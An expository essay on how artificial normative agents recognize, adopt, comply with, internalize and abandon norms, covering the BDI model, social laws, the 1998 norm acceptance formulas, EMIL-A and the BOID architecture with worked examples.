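# How artificial agents adopt, comply with, internalize and abandon norms

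## Norms inside an agent's mind: the basic ideas

A normative agent is an artificial agent, usually a computer program, that represents norms explicitly and reasons about them when deciding what to do. A norm, in this sense, is a prescription that some action is obligatory, forbidden or permitted for a set of agents in a context, such as the rule that drivers must stop at a red light. Researchers have designed normative agents since the late 1990s. Social scientists use them in simulations to study how order can arise in a population that nobody directs. Engineers want them for multi-agent systems, in which many separately written programs share an environment, such as an electronic market or an automated factory, and can easily interfere with each other.

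Most of these designs build on the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, an older account of how an agent decides, which originally did not include norms.

### The BDI model

The model goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued in 1987 that intentions play a role in practical reasoning that beliefs and desires cannot fill. Rao and Georgeff (1995) gave an engineering version of the argument in *BDI Agents*. Their main example is a system for sequencing aircraft arriving at an airport, which was then on trial in Sydney.

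Such a system has to keep track of its beliefs, desires and intentions. Its beliefs are its information about the world, such as the wind speed at some point on the approach. They can be wrong or out of date, because wind readings come in only from some aircraft at some times. Its desires are its objectives, such as landing one aircraft at 19:00, landing another at 19:01 and keeping the runway as busy as possible. These may conflict. Its intentions are the courses of action it has settled on, such as a particular flight path at a particular speed. Despite their names, these components can be simple. Rao and Georgeff note that the belief component may be a variable, a database or a set of logical expressions.

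Intentions are the least obvious of the three. A program that knows the state of the world and the value of each outcome could, in principle, work out the best action afresh at every moment. But the wind may change during the calculation, and constant recalculation delays landings. A program that always runs its plan to the end may keep following a plan that no longer makes sense. An intention is a stored choice that the system keeps by default and reconsiders only under stated conditions. The sequencing component at Sydney keeps to a landing order until it believes that all the aircraft have landed in that order, or until it no longer believes that the next one can make its slot. It therefore keeps the same order when the wind shifts but every slot remains achievable.

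The designer decides how stubborn an agent should be. In Rao and Georgeff's terms, a "blindly committed" agent refuses any change of belief or desire that conflicts with its commitments. A "single-minded" agent drops a commitment when its beliefs change, and an "open-minded" agent drops one when either its beliefs or its desires change.

A decision passes from perception to action in a loop. In 2020 de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan, in *BDI Agent Architectures*, laid the loop out in four steps:

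1. The agent collects new events: changes in the environment, new goals, and subgoals left over from the previous round.
2. It updates its beliefs.
3. It searches its plan library, a stock of ready-made recipes. Each recipe has a trigger and a condition that the agent's beliefs must satisfy. A recipe that fits starts a new intention or extends an existing one.
4. It carries out the next step of one intention, and the loop begins again.

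Rao and Georgeff's version also ends each round by discarding desires that the agent has achieved and intentions that it can no longer carry out. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025), a survey of attempts to add learning components to such agents, still defines beliefs, desires and intentions in much the same way.

A norm has no obvious place in this scheme. A belief that drivers must stop at red does not, on its own, make anyone brake. Treating the norm as a desire would give it some force, but Castelfranchi (2013), in *Cognitivizing "Norms". Norm Internalization and Processing*, objects that desires start inside the agent, while a duty is a goal that the agent has to import from someone else, such as a group or an authority. Castelfranchi concludes that a normative agent needs an architecture that goes beyond beliefs, desires and intentions. Rao and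 Georgeff had left room for this, since they argued that an agent needs these three components, not that the three were enough.

### Rules that an agent cannot break

An early line of work, which began in 1992, avoided the problem by keeping norms out of the agent's mind. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, considered mobile robots that are programmed by different people and share the same paths. When two robots meet head-on, they could appeal to a central traffic controller or negotiate until each agrees to move a little to its right. Either method works for two robots, but with a hundred, the controller may get more requests than it can handle and the robots may have to negotiate at every step. A simpler solution is for the programmers to agree beforehand that every robot keeps to the right of the path. This prevents head-on collisions, so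 the robots don't need to negotiate.

Shoham and Tennenholtz called such an agreement a social law, and they gave it a precise form. A constraint is a pair (*a*, φ), where *a* is an action and φ describes the states in which that action is forbidden. A social law is a set of constraints, at most one for each action. A function *T* then takes the current state *s*, an action *a* and the law in force, and returns the set of states that could come next. If the law forbids *a* in *s*, the function returns the empty set:

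*T*(*s*, *a*, law) = ∅ whenever φ is true in *s*.

A forbidden action therefore leads to no state in the model. The model contains no state in which a robot has driven on the left, so it cannot represent a collision caused by breaking the law or a penalty for breaking it.

Designing a good law is difficult. One of Shoham and Tennenholtz's traffic laws sends every robot along a fixed snaking route through all the points of a grid. No two robots ever collide, but a robot may have to travel the whole grid to reach an adjacent point. A more permissive law, for robots that can sense their immediate neighbors, uses a network of one-way lanes and lets each robot choose much more of its route. In general, a law should restrict agents enough that each can rely on the others, while still letting each reach its goals. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding such a law is NP-complete in general, which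 means that no known method solves every case quickly. They did not find this too discouraging, because the designers need to do it only once.

That holds only if the system stays the same, as they acknowledged. Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget (2020), in *A Norm Emergence Framework for Normative MAS*, point out that norms set at design time usually stay fixed for the life of the system, even as the environment changes and some of them become pointless. An agent that could pick up a new norm while running would not have this problem. Its programmer also would not need to know the norm in advance, which matters in a system that programs written by strangers can join.

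Letting agents learn regular behavior from one another partly achieves this. In many simulations, each agent comes to prefer one action through repeated encounters, and researchers say a norm has emerged once a set percentage of the population acts alike. But these agents have only a habit, without any representation of a rule. Morris-Martin and her coauthors note that different subsets of the population may settle on different habits, and that agents can be confused about which norm prevails.

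*An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes regimented norms, which agents cannot violate, from regulated norms, which they can violate at the risk of some consequence. One argument for letting agents break norms is that regimentation takes away some of their autonomy. Another is that a central authority that blocks every violation becomes impractical in a large, widely distributed system. Breaking a rule is also sometimes the right thing to do, and two rules sometimes require incompatible actions. Castelfranchi makes the more basic objection that a norm is a norm only if the agent could violate it. By that standard, the keep-right law is not a norm for the robots, although it may well be one for their programmers, who could have written something else.

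An agent can represent a norm in its own reasoning and still be unable to break it. In an architecture called NoA, as Yan and her coauthors describe it, agents represent the norms they have adopted, then filter out every action that would violate one. By contrast, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) includes in its review of several normative architectures one for "deliberative normative agents", which can recognize a norm, adopt it, or deliberately violate it when the context calls for that.

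### Five events at a red light

"Following a norm" can mean several different things when an agent, such as a driver approaching a red light, can know a rule and still break it.

She *recognizes* the norm when she comes to believe that drivers must stop at red and that this applies to her as a driver. She may also believe that the police enforce it. These are all normative beliefs, but they do not commit her to anything. A bank robber in a getaway car has the same beliefs but no goal of stopping. Castelfranchi similarly argues that someone who knowingly defies a norm still acknowledges it as a norm.

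She *adopts* the norm when she forms the goal of stopping because she believes that the norm exists. If she wants to pull over because her passenger feels sick, her goal of stopping is not a normative goal, since she would have it even if the light were green. A driver who has adopted the norm may still fail to stop. Her brakes may give out on the ice, or her passenger may be bleeding badly, in which case she still has the goal of stopping but gives priority to getting to the hospital.

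She *complies* when the car stops at the line. Compliance here means behavior alone, so a driver whose engine happens to stall at the line has complied too, even if she never saw the light. Castelfranchi would not accept this as satisfying the norm. In his example, someone on a bus believes she has a right to another passenger's seat. If the passenger gets up because the bus has reached his stop, or out of pity, or for two dollars, she gets the seat, but he has not acknowledged her right. Castelfranchi is surely right that people care about the difference, but it is easier to study with one word for what an agent does and other words for why it does it.

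Whether she has *internalized* the norm is harder to observe. Suppose she stops every day at a junction with a camera only to avoid the fine. She has adopted the norm and complies with it perfectly, but if the city removes the camera, she will drive through. Another driver stops at the same junction at three in the morning, even with no camera and nobody around. Only the second driver has internalized the norm, meaning that she no longer depends on external enforcement to comply. While the camera is up, an observer cannot tell the two drivers apart. A driver who has internalized the norm should still make exceptions to it, such as going through a red light when a police officer waves her on.

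Finally, she *abandons* the norm if she stops holding the goal that it gave rise to. She might conclude that the light is stuck on red and give up waiting for it, or move to a town where nobody stops at night and, after some months, no longer mean to stop either. Many internalized norms are never abandoned. If she runs a red light once because she has an injured passenger, she violates the norm but does not abandon it, provided that she still means to stop at the next one. Conversely, a driver who has given up the goal may go on stopping for weeks because there is always cross traffic. A driver can also abandon a norm that she never internalized. If she stopped only because of the camera, she abandons the norm when the camera is removed, even though she still knows what the law says.

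These events therefore usually, but not always, happen in the order listed. None of them can be reliably inferred from another, and a record of good behavior is weak evidence about an agent's motives.

### What different authors mean by "internalize"

Researchers do not use these words consistently, and "internalize" causes the most confusion. For Morris-Martin and colleagues, internalizing a norm means "making an internal representation of the norm". This happens as soon as the agent hears about the norm and adds it to its beliefs. The agent considers whether to adopt the norm only afterwards. Some of the agents they discuss decide once and then apply the norm wherever it is relevant, while others decide again every time they act.

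Yan and colleagues describe a life cycle in which agents first adopt a norm and then internalize it, meaning that the norm enters into their decisions. In EMIL-I-A, an architecture built to model internalization, the term has a more demanding meaning. An agent that used to comply for the sake of rewards and penalties internalizes the norm when it comes to treat compliance as an end in itself.

These definitions disagree about easy cases. The bank robber has internalized the traffic law under the first definition, because he has a representation of it. The driver who stops for the camera has internalized it under the second, because the rule affects her decisions every morning. Neither has internalized it under the third. So a report that an artificial agent "internalizes norms" could mean that it keeps a list of rules, or that it would keep following them if nobody were checking, which is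 the claim people usually care about.

Even the third definition may not capture everything people mean when they call a rule someone's own. The robots that keep to the right need no threat of a penalty and will always do so, even on an empty path. But they have no belief that the rule exists, no goal of following it, and never had a motive that could change. A designer can easily make behavior independent of enforcement by building agents that have no beliefs or motives about the rule. It is harder to say what must change inside an agent that can recognize a rule, weigh it against other things it wants, and break it, for a rule it follows to become its own.

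## Adoption: from believing in a norm to having a goal

An agent can believe that drivers must stop at red without having the goal of stopping. In *Autonomous Norm Acceptance* (1998), Conte, Castelfranchi and Dignum worked out what else the agent needs before it forms that goal. They called the step from belief to goal "acceptance". EMIL-A, a later architecture based on the same theory, calls it "adoption".

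The theory is about agents that Conte, Castelfranchi and Dignum call norm-autonomous. Nobody can simply insert a duty into such an agent, which has to take the duty on itself. Going by Castelfranchi's later summary, the agent can do four things with a norm:

1. It recognizes the norm, which means telling norms apart from other demands and habits.
2. It works out whether the norm applies to it.
3. It accepts the norm by forming a corresponding goal.
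4. It decides whether to comply.

The robots that could only keep to the right had none of these abilities. In the summary, the agent can also prescribe the norm to others, watch what they do, and react when they keep or break it.

### Doing something because someone else wants it

People open windows, pass the salt and fill orders because someone else wants them to. Castelfranchi treats norm adoption as a special case of this. An agent *x* adopts the goal *p* from an agent *y* when *x* comes to have *p* as a goal just because *x* believes that *y* has it:

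Adopt(*x*, *y*, *p*) = R-Goal(*x*, *p*, Bel(*x*, Goal(*y*, *p*)))

R-Goal stands for a relativized goal, which an agent keeps only as long as it holds some stated belief or further goal. Here it is the belief that *y* wants *p*. Andrighetto, Villatoro and Conte (2010), in *Norm internalization in artificial societies*, give the example of someone who wants to go to the beach tomorrow because she expects sun, and no longer wants to go once she stops expecting it. Similarly, someone who opens a window because a colleague wants it open loses that reason for keeping it open once the colleague is cold.

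Castelfranchi concedes that this formula is too loose, since it also fits imitation. For example, a boy may want a drum kit just because his friend wants one. In a tighter version, *x* has the goal that *y* obtains *p*, which includes *y* knowing that *p* has come about. By this definition, the boy has adopted his friend's goal only if he wants his friend to get a drum kit.

An agent need not be kind to adopt another's goal. Adoption can be terminal, meaning that the adopter seeks no further advantage, but Castelfranchi thinks this is rare. More often it is instrumental, as when a baker wants her customers to have bread because they pay for it. It can also be cooperative, when two agents need each other to achieve the same goal, like two people carrying a piano down a staircase. Cooperative adopters have less reason to cheat, because a mover who lets go of the piano thwarts his own goal,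 while the baker may gain by selling underweight loaves if nobody weighs them.

A norm differs from a colleague's wish because it covers a whole class of agents. An agent believes that some authority wants every member of a class *C* to do *a*, notices that it belongs to *C*, and derives the goal of doing *a* itself. It may also adopt the goal that the other members do *a*. Castelfranchi uses this second goal to explain why people who follow a norm are disappointed, and not just surprised, when others break it.

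### Telling a norm from an order

A mugger's demand for a wallet comes with a penalty and usually gets results, but it is not a norm. Andrighetto, Conte and Turrini point out in *Emergence In the Loop* that binding force does not distinguish norms, because other commands have it too. An agent has to believe that *there is a norm* requiring the action, and this depends on who issued the requirement. The agent also has to recognize that the norm applies to it. For example, a rule that members of a profession must register has no effect on someone who does not realize she practices that profession.

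In the 1998 theory, the agent runs three checks on a candidate norm. For example, a program that controls a factory's furnaces might receive an instruction to keep sulfur emissions below 50 kilograms a day.

The program can check whether the instruction follows from a norm it already recognizes. If it recognizes a law that caps the valley's emissions at 500 kilograms and divides the cap equally among ten factories, it can derive its own limit.

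An agent can check whether the issuer of a norm has authority. A message from the environmental agency passes this check, but the same message from a competing factory does not, even if the competitor could cause trouble.

The program can also check the issuer's motives. If the official who drafted the limit owns the only company that sells suitable filters, the program has grounds to think that the limit serves the official's private interest, and to reject it as a norm.

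This last check looks the hardest to program, because it needs a model of what the issuer wants. It also seems to conflict with Castelfranchi's later work, in which the people subject to a norm need neither understand its purpose nor agree with it. *The Goals of Norms* (Castelfranchi, 2018) gives the example of seat belts, which drivers must wear whether or not they think belts are good for them. The two views are compatible if the agent asks only whether the issuer is acting in its official role, and not whether the norm is a good idea, but the two questions may be hard to separate in practice. A program that cannot follow the technical reasons for a 50-kilogram limit will often be unable to spot a corrupt limit either, and Castelfranchi accepts that people are frequently in this position with respect to the law.

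### The acceptance rule

When a candidate passes the checks, the agent has a normative belief but still no goal. The step from belief to goal is formula 12 of the 1998 paper. With the symbols somewhat simplified, it is:

Bel(*x*, O(*q*)) ∧ Goal(*x*, *p*) ∧ Bel(*x*, Means(Obey(*q*), *p*)) → Goal(*x*, Obey(*q*))

Here O(*q*) is a norm that obliges *x* to bring about *q*, Obey(*q*) means that the norm is fulfilled, and Means(*a*, *p*) says that *a* is a means to *p*. So if *x* believes that the norm exists, has some goal *p*, and believes that fulfilling the norm is a means to *p*, *x* forms the goal of fulfilling the norm. This goal is relativized, which means *x* keeps it only as long as the reasons for it hold.

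A normative belief alone therefore never creates a goal. An agent could know the entire legal code and adopt none of it if obeying the law would not serve any of its goals. Designing agents this way makes sense because complying with a norm generally requires some sacrifice, and anyone with the authority to issue norms could control an agent that turned every norm it recognized into a goal.

Formula 14 differs in what serves the agent's goal:

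Bel(*x*, O(*q*)) ∧ Goal(*x*, *p*) ∧ Bel(*x*, Means(*q*, *p*)) → Goal(*x*, *q*)

Now *q* itself, the state of affairs that the norm prescribes, is the means to *p*, and would be even if nobody had prescribed it. Conte, Castelfranchi and Dignum call this internalizing the norm. An example from Andrighetto and colleagues fits the formula. Someone gives up smoking and after a few days notices that food has started to taste again. She has converted the norm into an ordinary goal, because she now has a reason to stay off cigarettes that has nothing to do with the norm.

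Both formulas can apply to the furnace program. Suppose it has the goal of keeping the factory's operating license and believes that the agency revokes the licenses of factories that exceed the limit. By formula 12, it adopts the goal of fulfilling the norm. Suppose instead that the factory's owner has given it the goal of keeping the air clean in the workers' housing next door, and it works out that emissions below 50 kilograms would achieve this. By formula 14, it forms the goal of low emissions, and the agency's instruction has only drawn its attention to a useful number.

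On an ordinary day, an observer would see no difference between the license program and the clean-air program. They come apart when something changes:

- If the agency repeals the limit, the license program drops its goal and the clean-air program keeps it.
- If the workers move out and the houses stand empty, the clean-air program drops its goal and the license program keeps it.
- If a new filter could cheaply bring emissions down to 10 kilograms, the clean-air program may have a reason to install it. The license program has none, because 50 is enough.
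- If a sensor fails and reports half the true emissions, the license is safe but the air is not.

The broken sensor exposes a weakness of formula 12. The license program has the goal of fulfilling the norm, which a false reading does not do, but it has that goal only as a means to keeping the license. If it finds an easier way to keep the license, such as a false reading that nobody checks, nothing in the formula makes it prefer to fulfill the norm.

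The clean-air program keeps to the limit without enforcement, and in that sense it has internalized the norm. It is less clear that it still follows the norm. In 2013 Castelfranchi listed agreement with a norm's content among the wrong reasons for doing what it prescribes, along with pity, friendship and fear. By that standard, the program is acting on a preference that happens to match the law rather than obeying it. Internalizing a norm, as the 1998 theory describes it, therefore comes close to replacing the norm with a preference.

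### Must obedience serve some other goal?

Formula 12 assumes that all norm adoption is instrumental. One objection is that people sometimes accept a norm just because it is a norm. Someone who finds a wallet in an empty street may hand it in without expecting a reward, fearing a penalty or caring about the owner.

Castelfranchi, one of the theory's three authors, later wrote that norm adoption is ideally "non-instrumental, not for convenience, just terminal", and that obeying to avoid a sanction is second best. A soldier should obey a general's order because it comes from the right person, not out of friendship, fear or agreement with the plan. Castelfranchi also separates two meanings of "ought". The technical one applies *if* you want something, as in "to open this door, you have to turn the key". The deontic one, found in norms, is just "you have to". Formula 12 seems to turn every deontic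 "ought" into a technical one, since the furnace program has to limit its emissions only if it wants to keep its license.

A defender of the formula can reply that respect for norms may itself be one of the agent's goals. Let *p* be the goal of doing whatever legitimate norms require. Fulfilling the emissions limit then serves *p*, so formula 12 applies as written, without a license or fine. Castelfranchi came close to this reply in *The Goals of Norms*, which describes an internalized goal of adopting a norm once one has recognized it as a norm. The reply also handles a case from the 2013 paper, in which a mother wants her son to brush his teeth to prevent decay. The boy knows nothing about decay and brushes them to obey his mother and make her happy, so brushing serves a goal of his own even though he does not share her purpose.

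This reply may save the premise only by making it empty. If a theorist may credit an agent with a goal of respecting norms whenever it adopts a norm for no visible gain, nothing could count against the premise, which would amount to the truism that agents act on their goals. The word "means" also fits somewhat poorly. Paying a fee is a means to a license because the payment brings the license about. Staying under the emissions limit is itself a case of respecting a norm, and does not bring about that respect as a further result.

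I think this objection is close to decisive for people. It is weaker for programs, because a designer can check whether a program was given a goal of respecting norms and doesn't have to guess after the fact. Saying that an agent has this goal also leads to predictions that could turn out false. The agent should be ready to adopt any norm that passes the three checks, even a new and pointless one, while an agent that cares only about one particular norm should not. If an agent loses the goal of respecting norms, it should also lose every goal it adopted solely on that basis.

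The premise also excludes some designs that people have proposed, including one that Dignum, another of the 1998 authors, later worked on with Kinny and Sonenberg. *From Desires, Obligations and Norms to Goals* represents norms and obligations as sources of motivation in their own right, alongside desires. The agent generates its goals from all three together, using preference orderings to settle conflicts.

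Their example is a software agent that has to buy one book and can spend at most $50. Through bad luck it ends up committed to three sellers: $40 to Amazon, $35 to eBay and $28 to a broker. Its desire to spend as little as possible favors the broker, even if it has to pay Amazon a $10 cancellation fee. Paying Amazon is the best option given the penalties for breaking its obligations. But the agent also has a norm of putting public commitments first when commitments conflict, which favors eBay. In this design, the agent weighs the norm directly against its desire to save money. Under formula 12, it would do so only if honoring the norm served a further goal, such as keeping a good reputation.

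So the premise is a substantive design choice for an artificial agent. It requires every goal that comes from a norm to depend on a goal the agent already had. Formula 12 cannot explain how an agent might acquire respect for norms in the first place. Castelfranchi describes how children seem to acquire it. A mother first says that she does not want her child to use dirty words. Later she says that one *should not* use them, and when the child asks why, she answers simply that it is not allowed. Parents also punish children in the hope that they will eventually obey for reasons other than avoiding punishment. Castelfranchi calls this a paradox, and it is a serious problem for formula 12, because a child who adopted norms only by that rule would learn from punishment only that obedience prevents it. Either the designer must supply respect for norms at the start, or the agent needs another mechanism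 that can produce it.

### How EMIL-A finds out that a norm exists

The three checks assume that the agent already has a candidate norm to examine. In an open system, where nobody gives the agent a list of rules, it first has to notice one. Researchers built EMIL-A for this purpose, in a European project on how new norms arise and spread. *How Social Norms Can Make the World More Regular and Better* (Cecconi, Andrighetto and Conte, 2013) describes it as a chain of three modules that, in turn, recognize norms, adopt them as goals and decide whether to comply.

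The recognition module receives each input as a record with four entries: who acted or spoke, what action the input concerns, what type of input it is, and who observed it. An input may be a piece of behavior or a message. Some messages merely state a fact or make a request. Others contain an explicitly normative term, such as "must", "may" or "impolite". A norm about answering questions would pass through the module as follows:

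1. The agent hears "You must answer when asked" or "It is impolite not to answer when asked". Because the message contains a normative term, it goes straight to the second layer of the agent's working memory, where it produces a candidate belief: one must answer when asked.
2. The candidate sharpens the agent's attention. It now also registers weaker evidence in the first layer, such as other agents answering questions, the statement that Paul answers when asked, or the request "Could you answer when asked?"
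3. If the share of agents that it sees complying passes a threshold, the candidate becomes a full normative belief. The agent stores it on its normative board, a long-term memory that ranks norms by salience, meaning how active and important each norm seems to be in the group.
4. If the agent meets no further instances within a fixed time, it discards the candidate.

When an input concerns a norm that is already on the board, the module only updates the norm's salience.

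An agent of this kind therefore needs to hear a prescription and also see others follow it. This stops it from inferring a duty to carry an umbrella from a crowd of people carrying umbrellas, and stops a single stranger from creating a norm by announcing one. But the agent will fail to recognize a speed limit that everyone ignores, or a law that took effect an hour ago. The 1998 checks would accept both, since the legislature has authority whether or not anyone obeys. But EMIL-A, as Cecconi and colleagues describe it, has no test of authority or motive. Anyone who says "must" can introduce a candidate norm, which becomes a norm if enough agents then behave accordingly. An onlooker who saw the mugger's victims comply could in principle learn that one must hand over one's wallet.

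According to Andrighetto and colleagues, a recognized norm activates three kinds of normative belief. The main normative belief is that the norm exists, for instance that there is a limit on sulfur emissions. The belief of pertinence identifies the agents it applies to, in this case the factories in the valley. The enforcement belief is that obeying the norm brings some reward or violating it brings some penalty. An agent needs the first two beliefs to be guided by the norm, but it can be guided without the third, because a norm can exist without being enforced.

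Yet in EMIL-A this supposedly optional belief supplies the motive. Cecconi and colleagues give a general adoption rule close to formula 12. An agent adopts another's goal if it believes that achieving it will raise the chances of achieving one of its own earlier goals, whatever that goal is. In the version that Andrighetto and colleagues describe, however, the adoption module makes the normative goal depend on expected enforcement, so the agent adopts the norm to avoid punishment. Every EMIL-A agent of this type is like the license program, and should lose its normative goal when it stops expecting penalties. The later extension EMIL-I-A is meant to remove this dependence, so that the goal rests on the main normative belief alone. Formula 12 allows such a goal only if the agent also has a goal of respecting norms.

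Cecconi and colleagues tested the effect of norm recognition alone. Their simulated agents move around a grid and color each cell red, black or grey, trying to match their neighbors and to avoid interfering with nearby colors. A red cell scores 2 points of interference for each black cell in view and 0.75 for each grey one. Black cells are scored the same way, with red and black swapped. A grey cell scores only 0.75 for each red or black cell, so grey is generally the least disruptive choice. Some agents can also recognize norms from messages such as "You must use grey" and follow the most salient one.

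The researchers averaged thirty runs for each mix of agents. Without norm-recognizers, the whole grid always ended up one color, which could be any of the three. A larger share of norm-recognizers led to more grey cells and more runs that ended with two colors, one of which was always grey. The researchers conclude that imitation is enough to produce regularity, but that norm-recognizers are more likely to reach a socially desirable result.

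This is at best indirect evidence about adoption. To keep the simulation simple, the researchers implemented only the recognition module and used its output to determine the agents' decisions. No agent checked whether obeying would serve its other goals, the essential step in the 1998 theory. Also, grey is the better outcome only if someone outside the model has a reason to prefer less interference.

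In the full design, an adopted norm goes to the compliance module as one goal among others. The module acts on it unless the agent has already achieved it or it conflicts with a more important goal, in which case the module suspends it until conditions change. The designer still has to decide which goals are more important.

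## BOID: settling conflicts by a fixed order of priority

In *The BOID Architecture*, Broersen, Dastani and colleagues (2001) design an agent around the ranking of its competing motives. BOID stands for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. The design is meant for an agent in a complex, noisy environment that receives more input than it can act on, and so mainly needs a way to decide which of its obligations and desires to pursue.

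### Four components and fifteen kinds of conflict

A BOID agent has a separate component for each of the four attitudes. In the simplest version, each component is a list of conditional rules of the form *a* → *w*, meaning "if *a*, then *w*". The component that holds a rule determines how the agent treats the rule's conclusion. The conclusion of the belief rule "if it rains, the streets are wet" is something the agent expects, while the conclusion of the obligation rule "if I go to the conference, I do not spend too much" is something for it to bring about. Some rules have no condition and always apply.

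Broersen and colleagues class obligations, which include norms and social commitments, as external motives for the agent, and desires as internal ones. Intentions result from earlier decisions, as in the BDI model.

Any combination of the components can produce a conflict. That makes fifteen kinds: four within a single component, six between two components, four among three, and one that involves all four. The paper gives an everyday example of each, including these:

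- *Obligations alone:* Someone must be honest and must be polite, but an honest answer would be impolite.
- *Belief and obligation:* Someone must visit her mother-in-law this weekend but thinks she has no time.
- *Obligation and intention:* She must visit her mother-in-law but already plans to go to a conference.
- *Obligation and desire:* Someone wants to smoke in his office, where smoking is forbidden.
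- *Belief, intention and desire:* Someone intends to go to a conference and wants to travel cheaply, but knows that the trip will be expensive.

In the last example, no two of the three attitudes conflict. The traveler's intention and desire would be compatible if the conference were nearby. An agent that compared its attitudes only in pairs would miss the conflict among all three.

### Calculating an extension

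The agent settles conflicts by applying its rules one at a time. Each rule has a priority number, ρ, and a lower number means a higher priority. The calculation runs as follows:

1. The agent starts with its observations, which no rule can override.
2. It finds the applicable rules. A rule *a* → *w* is applicable if the set of conclusions so far contains *a* and does not contain the negation of *w*.
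3. It applies the applicable rule with the lowest number and adds *w* to the set, along with anything that follows logically.
4. It feeds the enlarged set back to step 2, since the new conclusion may satisfy the condition of another rule. It stops when nothing changes.

In symbols, with *W* for the observations and Th(*S*) for everything that follows logically from a set *S*:

*E*₀ = *W*

*E*ᵢ₊₁ = Th(*E*ᵢ ∪ {*w*}), where *a* → *w* is the applicable rule with the lowest ρ

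The finished set, called an extension, combines what the agent expects to be true with what it will try to make true. A planning component then looks for actions that would achieve the goals in the extension. The agent acts, updates its components, observes the world again and calculates a new extension.

Read literally, the 2001 definition keeps a rule applicable after the agent has used it, so the agent would apply the same top-ranked rule forever. *A Classification of Cognitive Agents* (Dastani and van der Torre, 2002) fixed this by also requiring that the rule's conclusion not already be in the set.

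The agent applies its rules in order of priority, highest first. Once a rule adds its conclusion to the set, rules with the opposite conclusion can no longer apply, so the agent never compares two conflicting rules directly.

### How the order makes an agent type

BOID ranks an agent's components, so all the rules of one component come before all the rules of the next. This order is the agent's type and is written as four letters. A BIOD agent applies belief rules first, then intentions, then obligations, then desires. Whenever it adds a conclusion, it returns to its belief rules to work out the consequences before it considers another motive.

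Of the 24 possible orders, Broersen and colleagues consider only the six that put beliefs first, and they call agents with these orders realistic. An example from the philosopher Richmond Thomason shows why. An agent wants to take a long vacation, but it believes that it cannot get time off and that without time off there will be no vacation. If it applies its beliefs first, it concludes that there will be no vacation, and the desire cannot apply. If it applies the desire first, the vacation is already in the set when the agent gets to its beliefs. It adds that it cannot get time off, but the rule that would exclude the vacation can no longer apply. The agent then plans a vacation that it has no time to take, which is wishful thinking. Putting obligations before beliefs would have a similar effect.

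Beliefs should also override intentions that have become impossible. This happens too in the KGP model, a different design without BOID's agent types. According to *Computational Logic Foundations of KGP Agents* (2014), a KGP agent retracts an action it can no longer carry out and, if there is time, makes a new plan.

Putting beliefs first can block desires that don't really conflict with them. *Beliefs, Obligations, Intentions, and Desires as Components in an Agent Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and van der Torre, 2005) gives the example of an agent that believes its fence is white and wants it to be green. If the designer writes both rules without times, the belief blocks the desire and the agent never paints the fence. The conflict is only apparent, because the belief is about the present and the desire is about the future.

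The six realistic types differ in how they rank the other three components. Dastani and van der Torre describe an agent that must pay off a debt, intends to attend a conference and wants to go on holiday, but can afford only one of these. The table shows what each type would do, and what it would do if its first choice became impossible.

| Type | First choice | Second choice | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
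| BIOD | Conference | Debt | Stable, social |
| BIDO | Conference | Holiday | Stable, selfish |
| BOID | Debt | Conference | Social |
| BODI | Debt | Holiday | Social |
| BDIO | Holiday | Conference | Selfish |
| BDOI | Holiday | Debt | Selfish |

In the 2001 paper, stable agents, also called simple-minded, put intentions above both obligations and desires. Social agents put obligations above desires, and selfish agents do the reverse. The paper omits BIDO from its list of selfish types, although BIDO fits the definition and the paper calls a BIDO agent selfish in its hotel example. The 2002 paper includes BIDO in that list. It also counts BOID as stable, because its definition of stable requires only that intentions override desires.

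These names describe where an agent's motives come from, not whether the motives are good. An agent whose strongest desire is to give away its money would still be selfish in this sense if it did so before paying its debts. A social agent may behave badly if its obligations are bad. Other designers have used the same method with different labels. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* describes a framework in which social, rebellious and opportunistic profiles each select goals through a priority function.

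### The conference hotel

The paper's most complicated example involves all four components. An agent intends to go to a conference and must not spend too much on it. It can stay within its budget by combining a cheap flight with an expensive hotel, or an expensive flight with a cheap hotel. It wants the expensive hotel, but it knows that the secretary has already booked an expensive flight. Its rules are:

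- *Belief:* The flight is expensive.
- *Belief:* If I do not spend too much, the flight is cheap and the hotel is expensive.
- *Belief:* If I do not spend too much, the flight is expensive and the hotel is cheap.
- *Intention:* I go to the conference.
- *Obligation:* If I go to the conference, I do not spend too much.
- *Desire:* I stay in an expensive hotel.

The paper prints the two budget rules with the hotels swapped, which contradicts both its description of the case and its result. The rules above follow the description.

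A BIOD agent, which is social and stable, starts with no observations and reasons as follows:

1. It adds the belief that the flight is expensive. Neither budget rule applies yet, because the set does not say that the agent will limit its spending.
2. It adds the intention to go to the conference.
3. The obligation now applies, so the agent adds that it will not spend too much.
4. It returns to its beliefs. The budget rule with a cheap flight contradicts what it knows. The other budget rule applies, so it adds that the hotel is cheap.
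5. Its desire for an expensive hotel can no longer apply, and the calculation stops.

The extension is {expensive flight, conference, not too much money, cheap hotel}.

A BIDO agent has the same rules and takes the same first two steps. It then applies its desire and adds that it will stay in an expensive hotel. The paper gives its final extension as {expensive flight, conference, expensive hotel}. The agent has broken its obligation because it applied its desire first.

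By the paper's own definition, however, the calculation should continue. The agent is going to the conference, and the set does not contain the conclusion that it will spend too much, so the obligation is still applicable and the agent should add that it will not spend too much. Both budget rules then contradict something in the set, so neither applies. The agent is left with an expensive flight, an expensive hotel and the goal of not spending too much, without noticing that it cannot have all three.

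A person would see the problem, because the budget rules together imply that an expensive flight and an expensive hotel cost too much. But a BOID agent applies rules only from condition to conclusion. It cannot infer that a condition is false because the conclusion is false, so the designer has to add the missing belief as a separate rule.

In a revised example by Dastani and van der Torre, an agent intends to go to Washington, is obliged to take a cheap room and wants to stay near the conference site. Its belief rules say that a cheap room is not near the site and that a room near the site is not cheap. The BIDO agent applies its desire to stay near the site before its obligation. It concludes that the room will not be cheap, so the obligation can no longer apply. The BIOD agent applies the obligation first and takes a cheap room farther away.

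Even in this version, the BIDO agent's extension includes an expensive room near the site but does not record that the agent should have taken a cheap one. To apologize or make amends, the agent needs a further rule that applies when it violates an obligation.

### Choosing between whole extensions

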